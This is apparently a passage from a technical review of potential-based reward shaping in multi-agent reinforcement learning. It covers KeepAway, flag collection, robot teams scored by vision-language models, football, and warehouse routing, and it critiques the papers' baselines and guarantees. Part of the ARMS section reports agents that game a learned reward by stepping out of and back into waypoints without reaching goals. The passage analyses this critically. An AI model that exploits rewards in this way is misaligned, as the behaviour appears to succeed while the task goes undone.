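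Babes and colleagues included the two fixed strategies because careless direct bonuses for cooperating or retaliating could teach an agent to behave in these ways. An agent that always cooperated earned only about 0.1 points per round against a learner.

The benefit of shaping depends on how fast the opponent learns. The shaped agent had a step size of 0.01 and its opponent 0.02. After 100 updates, an entry's starting value still has a weight of 37% for the shaped agent, but only 13% for the opponent. The opponent could therefore adapt to the shaped agent's cooperative behaviour before it faded. Against a much slower learner, the shaped agent adapts to the opponent instead, and the advantage disappears. Babes and colleagues consider this unavoidable for an agent that has to influence learners and also respond well to fixed opponents.

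The potential also depends on the exact payoffs. If a lone defector got 5 points instead of 4, defecting once against Pavlov would be worth 5 + 0.9 × 28 = 30.2, more than the 30 for cooperating. Pavlov would no longer be an equilibrium, and a cooperative equilibrium would require a memory of two rounds.

### Takers in KeepAway

In KeepAway, a practice game from simulated robot football, a group of keepers tries to keep the ball in a small area while a group of takers, with one player fewer, tries to win it. Most researchers train the keeper who has the ball, which is close to a single-agent task. Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko (2011), in *Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway*, trained the takers, who must all decide at the same time whether to tackle or to mark a keeper.

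Three potential functions were designed to encourage teamwork among the takers, the agents trying to win the ball. The first encouraged all takers to spread out. The second encouraged one taker to tackle and the others to mark, though each could abandon its role if something else worked better. The third combined the first two. Good takers win the ball quickly, so shorter episodes are better.

On a 50 × 50 pitch, takers trained with shaping settled on a joint policy sooner than those trained without it, whether three keepers faced two takers or four faced three. In the larger game, they also won the ball sooner by the end of training, so shaping improved the team's final performance as well as its learning speed. The results are learning curves averaged over at least 25 runs. Devlin and colleagues report that shaping helped but don't rank the three heuristics, so the experiment supports both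 spreading out and taking roles without establishing which matters more. The role heuristic also differed between the games, taking the form of advice about actions in the smaller one and shaping based on states in the larger one.

They chose these two games to show the benefits of shaping, and report similar ones in games with up to five keepers. They add that a misleading heuristic could make the final result worse, but neither published example shows this. The longer *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* (2011) reaches the same general conclusion, that shaping can shorten learning and change the group's final performance.

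### Joint plans and conflicting plans

In *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Devlin and Kudenko (2016) applied the plan-based potentials of Grześ and Kudenko to teams. Two agents had to collect six flags in a seven-room grid world and then reach a goal. When both had arrived, each received 100 points for every flag the team had collected. Each agent could perceive only its own position and the flags it had picked up.

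With joint plans, a planner divided the flags between the agents in advance, two for agent 1 and four for agent 2. With individual plans, each agent planned to collect all six, as if it were alone. In both cases, the potential rose evenly as the agent worked through its plan, reaching 600, the highest possible base reward. It was zero at the goal.

Over 30 runs, both kinds of plan gave significantly better results than no shaping. Teams with joint plans did best and consistently learned to collect all six flags. With individual plans, agent 1 typically went straight to the goal and left its partner to collect everything. The team still collected all the flags but took longer, and at γ = 0.99 every ten extra steps reduced the reward by about 10%.

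The plans conflicted at the second flag. The agent that arrived too late could not complete its next step, so it earned no more shaping rewards for progress. Agent 1 still received the full reward for its partner's flags, so it lost little by not helping. In the few runs where it did help, it took flags from the end of its partner's plan instead of following the first steps of its own.

One of the two remedies Devlin and Kudenko tried was starting all Q-values at 600. This made agents explore more, and teams with individual plans then sometimes learned the coordinated solution. Their average improved, though not quite significantly (p = 0.064), and remained significantly below that of teams with joint plans. Learning also took longer, and with 12 flags it took so long that Devlin and Kudenko completed only one run.

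The other remedy was to reduce the overlap between the plans. Agents learned faster when the first conflict came later or fewer flags were in dispute. When the Q-values started at zero, a smaller overlap also improved the final result. But drawing up such plans requires coordinating the agents, which individual planning was supposed to make unnecessary.

Conflicts can also disappear because of where the agents start. When Devlin and Kudenko added a third agent in the middle of the map with 12 flags, fewer flags were in dispute, and agents with individual plans learned to share the work and did about as well as in the two-agent version. Unshaped teams did significantly worse than with two agents, as did teams whose potential included a count of the flags each agent had collected.

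### Different potentials for different situations

A potential that draws two robots towards the same doorway helps while they are far apart, but near the doorway one of them should wait. In *Context-sensitive reward shaping for sparse interaction multi-agent systems*, De Hauwere, Devlin and colleagues (2016) therefore gave each agent two potentials, one of them for coordination. The agent first learns alone, using only its own position. It also records how its later rewards vary with the other agent's position. Where a statistical test shows a difference, the agent adds the other's position to its state and switches to the coordination potential.

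In two grid worlds, both agents had to reach the same goal, with agent 1 arriving first. The right order earned 20 points in the smaller world and 600 in the larger one, called TunnelToGoal. The wrong order earned at most half as much, and a collision cost 10 points. When the agents were away from each other, each agent's potential rose as it progressed along a plan to the goal. During an interaction, agent 1 kept this potential, while agent 2 used one that discouraged it from approaching agent 1. The figures below are averages over the last 100 of 10,000 episodes in 20 runs.

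| Result | No shaping | Goal potential only | Context-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller world: reward | 12.96 | 14.05 | 14.25 |
| Smaller world: steps | 21.1 | 11.7 | 15.5 |
| TunnelToGoal: reward | 217.8 | 255.6 | 276.7 |
| TunnelToGoal: steps | 30.0 | 12.2 | 15.8 |
| TunnelToGoal: collisions | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

With the goal potential alone, the agents arrived fastest but more often in the wrong order. The context-sensitive version was slower but earned more reward. The goal potential still accounted for most of the gain in reward over no shaping, about five-sixths in the smaller world and two-thirds in the larger one. The remaining differences in reward are 1% and 8%, respectively, reported without any measure of the spread between runs.

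With only the coordination potential, the agents never reached the goal. Agent 2 lost reward for approaching the goal in the wrong order before it had learned that the goal was worth reaching, so it moved as far from agent 1 as it could. The same potential was useful once the agents knew their way to the goal.

De Hauwere and colleagues say that the equilibria stay the same because both shaping functions meet the usual conditions, but this argument only covers each function separately. When an agent switches between them, the program must also follow the timing rule for changing potentials. Otherwise, the agent might gain reward by moving back and forth between the two situations.

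De Hauwere and colleagues also tested the method on simulated air traffic, where three aircraft had to pass the same point in a set order. In a sample run, the aircraft learned to do so in 6, 7 and 8 steps, and an aircraft on its own needs at least 6. Over 50 runs, shaped agents learned to coordinate much sooner than unshaped ones. Shaped agents consulted each other's positions twice per episode, compared with six times for unshaped agents. However, the researchers calculated the coordination potential from the optimal policy, which a designer facing a new traffic conflict wouldn't have.

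### Contribution scores from camera images

When a team receives a single reward for the whole task, an agent can't easily tell how much its own actions contributed. *MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates this with a large multimodal model, a vision-language model like those in VLM-PBRS. The model compares camera images from two robots and picks the one contributing more to the team, or reports no difference. It makes each comparison in both orders, because such models can favour an image for its position. A statistical model then combines the answers into a score for each robot, and each robot's potential is its score after normalising all the scores to sum to 1.

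With two robots, a robot's share is simply the fraction of comparisons it wins, counting a tie as half. Suppose robot A's share falls from 0.75 to 0.5 and B's rises from 0.25 to 0.5. With γ = 0.99, their shaping rewards are

- A: 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.255
- B: 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.245

The two robots' shaping rewards add up to −0.01 whatever the robots do. A robot can therefore learn from its shaping reward whether it is doing better or worse than its partner, but not whether the team as a whole is making progress. If both robots approach a doorway equally well, their shares stay at 0.5 and neither gets useful guidance.

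Even so, the team's results improved greatly. In Pass Gate, two robots must get through a doorway without colliding. In Herd Sheep, three robots drive sheep into another room, and in Collect Ball, four robots gather balls. Robots drop out when their batteries run down and return later. The base reward is 1 for completing the task and −1 for a collision or running out of time. The table shows success rates after training with different weights on the shaping reward.

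| Weight | Pass Gate | Herd Sheep | Collect Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shaping) | 2% | 6% | 3% |
| 0.03 | 35% | 52% | 33% |
| 1 | 52% | 68% | 46% |
| 5 | 40% | 51% | 39% |

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler potential, for which the same model scored each robot directly from 0 to 1. On the three robot tasks, this was less stable and less successful overall than comparing pairs, though it was fairly competitive on Collect Ball. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, the two methods did about equally well on all five maps. Comparisons therefore seem to help most when a robot's contribution is hard to score in isolation. The experiments don't include a potential based on a measure such as distance to the doorway, so they don't show whether the multimodal model was needed.

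MARS-RA meets the main formal conditions, with matching discount factors and a potential of zero at the end of each episode. Wang and colleagues claim policy invariance only for fixed transition probabilities, but each robot's transition probabilities change while its teammates are learning. They also prove that more comparisons bring the scores closer to the multimodal model's preferences, provided its answers follow the assumed statistical model. More comparisons average out random errors but don't remove a consistent bias. In the main experiments, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model's answers matched a progress measure from inside the simulator about 70% of the time. Most of the errors occurred when the robots were facing walls and the images showed little else.

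Wang and colleagues scanned a room, trained agents in a simulation of it, and then had two real robots try to pass through the actual doorway. The robots succeeded in 16 of 25 attempts. The multimodal model is needed only during training, but it increased the time for 50 million steps from 16 hours to 30.

### Football tactics from a picture of the pitch

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a simulated football team to play more like people. Their agents controlled all 11 players and received a base reward only for goals. Without shaping, the agents often learned to let one player dribble towards the goal while the others gathered uselessly at the edge of the pitch.

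The program draws the game state as a picture. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, measures how similar the picture is to a sentence such as "The blue team is performing a coordinated attack." This similarity is the potential. Every 50 rounds of training, a second model processes a replay and selects the next sentence from a list of seven, which covers topics such as passing, defence and formation.

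Ma and colleagues compared their method, V-GEPF, with ordinary potential-based shaping that used *expected threat*, an estimate of how likely possession in each part of the pitch is to lead to a goal. They calculated expected threat from matches at the 2018 World Cup. Against strong opponents, V-GEPF reached a clearly higher win rate than either expected threat or no shaping. Against weak opponents, it learned more slowly but also finished ahead. The paper presents these results as curves. It reports a search for the best weight only for V-GEPF, so better tuning might explain part of its advantage.

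Ma and colleagues prove that the potential preserves the optimal policy and the Nash equilibria, so an ugly tactic that wins more often than a natural one is still better after shaping. The potential can therefore improve playing style only by steering learners that haven't found the best policy, or by leading them to one of several equilibria. It evidently had such an effect, because teams trained with a single fixed sentence developed a matching style, such as taking many shots when the sentence was about attacking.

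The weight on the shaping reward mattered here too. The team had a low win rate at a weight of 1, and Ma and colleagues suggest that the shaping reward overwhelmed the reward for goals. The team did best at 0.5 and worse at 0.1. A larger weight doesn't change the equilibria, so the lower win rate at a weight of 1 must come from how the agents learned.

### A learned reward and a simple distance potential

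The method in *ARMS* entirely replaces the base reward with one that a neural network learns for every step. The network is trained to rank pieces of experience in the same order as the base reward does. In the experiments, 8, 16 or 32 agents repeatedly had to reach goals on a 20 × 20 map full of obstacles without blocking each other. A route planner marked waypoints on the way to each goal, and entering a waypoint earned a reward of 0.01. To make the rewards sparse, the program usually delivered them only every 20 steps.

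The equilibrium guarantee requires an exact ranking of all trajectories, but the network learns from segments of only 16 steps. If the segments start at random, one in five contains no payout when payouts come every 20 steps, and nearly half contain none when they come every 30. A payout at the start of a segment also mostly rewards moves the agent made before the segment began. The theorem therefore motivates the method but doesn't cover the trained system.

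The PBRS comparison used the Manhattan distance to the goal as the potential. The figures show the total waypoint reward at the end of training, averaged over ten runs, for agents that each learned with their own PPO critic.

| Agents | No shaping | Distance potential | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 |
| 16 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 32 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |

ARMS had no advantage when the agents received the waypoint reward at every step. With sparse rewards, it performed much better than the distance potential, but that was a weak baseline because Manhattan distance ignores obstacles, which covered 30% of the map. The route planner had already found a path around them, so a potential based on the remaining length of that path would have been a fairer comparison.

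More importantly, these rewards are a poor measure of whether the agents reached their goals. Under the same training settings, a group of eight ARMS agents reached only about one goal every two 256-step episodes. Many had learned to step out of a waypoint and back in, earning 0.01 on every second move. Following the path earns 0.01 on every move, and each new goal brings new waypoints, so these agents were stuck in a local optimum. Collisions and blocked paths early in training make this behavior easy to fall into, and the learned reward then reinforced it.

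More exploration raised the number of goals reached per episode to about 9 for eight agents and from about 3 to 30 for 32 agents, with large differences between runs. The paper reports goals reached only for ARMS, so it doesn't show whether ARMS beat the distance potential at the actual task. On 50 new maps, the ARMS agents collided less often than the others. With 32 agents, they had 4.3 collisions per step, compared with 6.6 for the distance potential and 7.8 without shaping. Fewer collisions are a good sign, but agents that step back and forth in one place might also collide less.

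### Individual rewards that worked against the team

In the flag-collecting task, agent 1 could avoid collecting flags because it shared in its partner's reward. Devlin and Kudenko therefore tried a competitive reward, which presumably rewarded agents only for their own flags. Agent 1 did start collecting flags, but the teams no longer found all six. Each agent followed its plan for two or three flags and then went to the goal, since the other agent might already have taken the next flag. Even teams with coordinated plans performed worse. This is direct evidence that an individual reward can hurt a team, although Devlin and Kudenko show the result only as curves. The competitive reward also changes the base reward, so the guarantee that shaping preserves equilibria doesn't apply.

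*SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar drawback in a simulated factory where up to eight agents carried items between machines. Agents earned 1 point for each finished processing task and lost 0.1 per step. Further penalties discouraged using the wrong machine, leaving the marked paths and colliding. The full set of penalties reduced violations with both four and eight agents. It didn't slow four agents down, but it made eight take longer to finish. The slowdown occurred with three learning algorithms, two of which used a shared reward, so individual rewards can't be the only cause.

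Breaking these rules gave the agents no advantage in the simulation, so a perfect learner could have obeyed them without losing time. Ritz and colleagues suggest that the penalties hindered exploration. When they added some of the penalties only after the agents had learned the basic task, independent Q-learning agents with neural networks kept violations low and worked almost as fast as without the extra penalties. The delay worked less well for the other two algorithms.

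Ritz and colleagues wrote all these rewards as differences in a potential, but there was no separate base reward for the theorem to apply to. In most tests, they used a discount factor of 1 for shaping and 0.95 for learning. In a test with emergency stops, they set both to 1 and the final potential to zero, to keep the theorem's guarantee. Taken literally, these settings make every episode's rewards add up to the same total, whatever the agents do. The agents learned useful behaviour anyway, perhaps because their networks didn't predict the deduction at the end of the episode.

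In *Effects of Shaping a Reward on Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, a study of KeepAway keepers, Arai argues that well-chosen individual rewards improve cooperation more than a shared reward does, while badly chosen ones make it worse. For example, rewarding each keeper's own time on the ball doesn't always increase the team's possession.

There is less evidence that strictly potential-based individual rewards can make a team perform worse than it would with no shaping. De Hauwere and colleagues' coordination potential stopped agents from reaching the goal, but they give no figures for this failure. The best-measured case is Devlin and Kudenko's small coordination game, in which the bad potential led the agents to play safe instead of coordinating.
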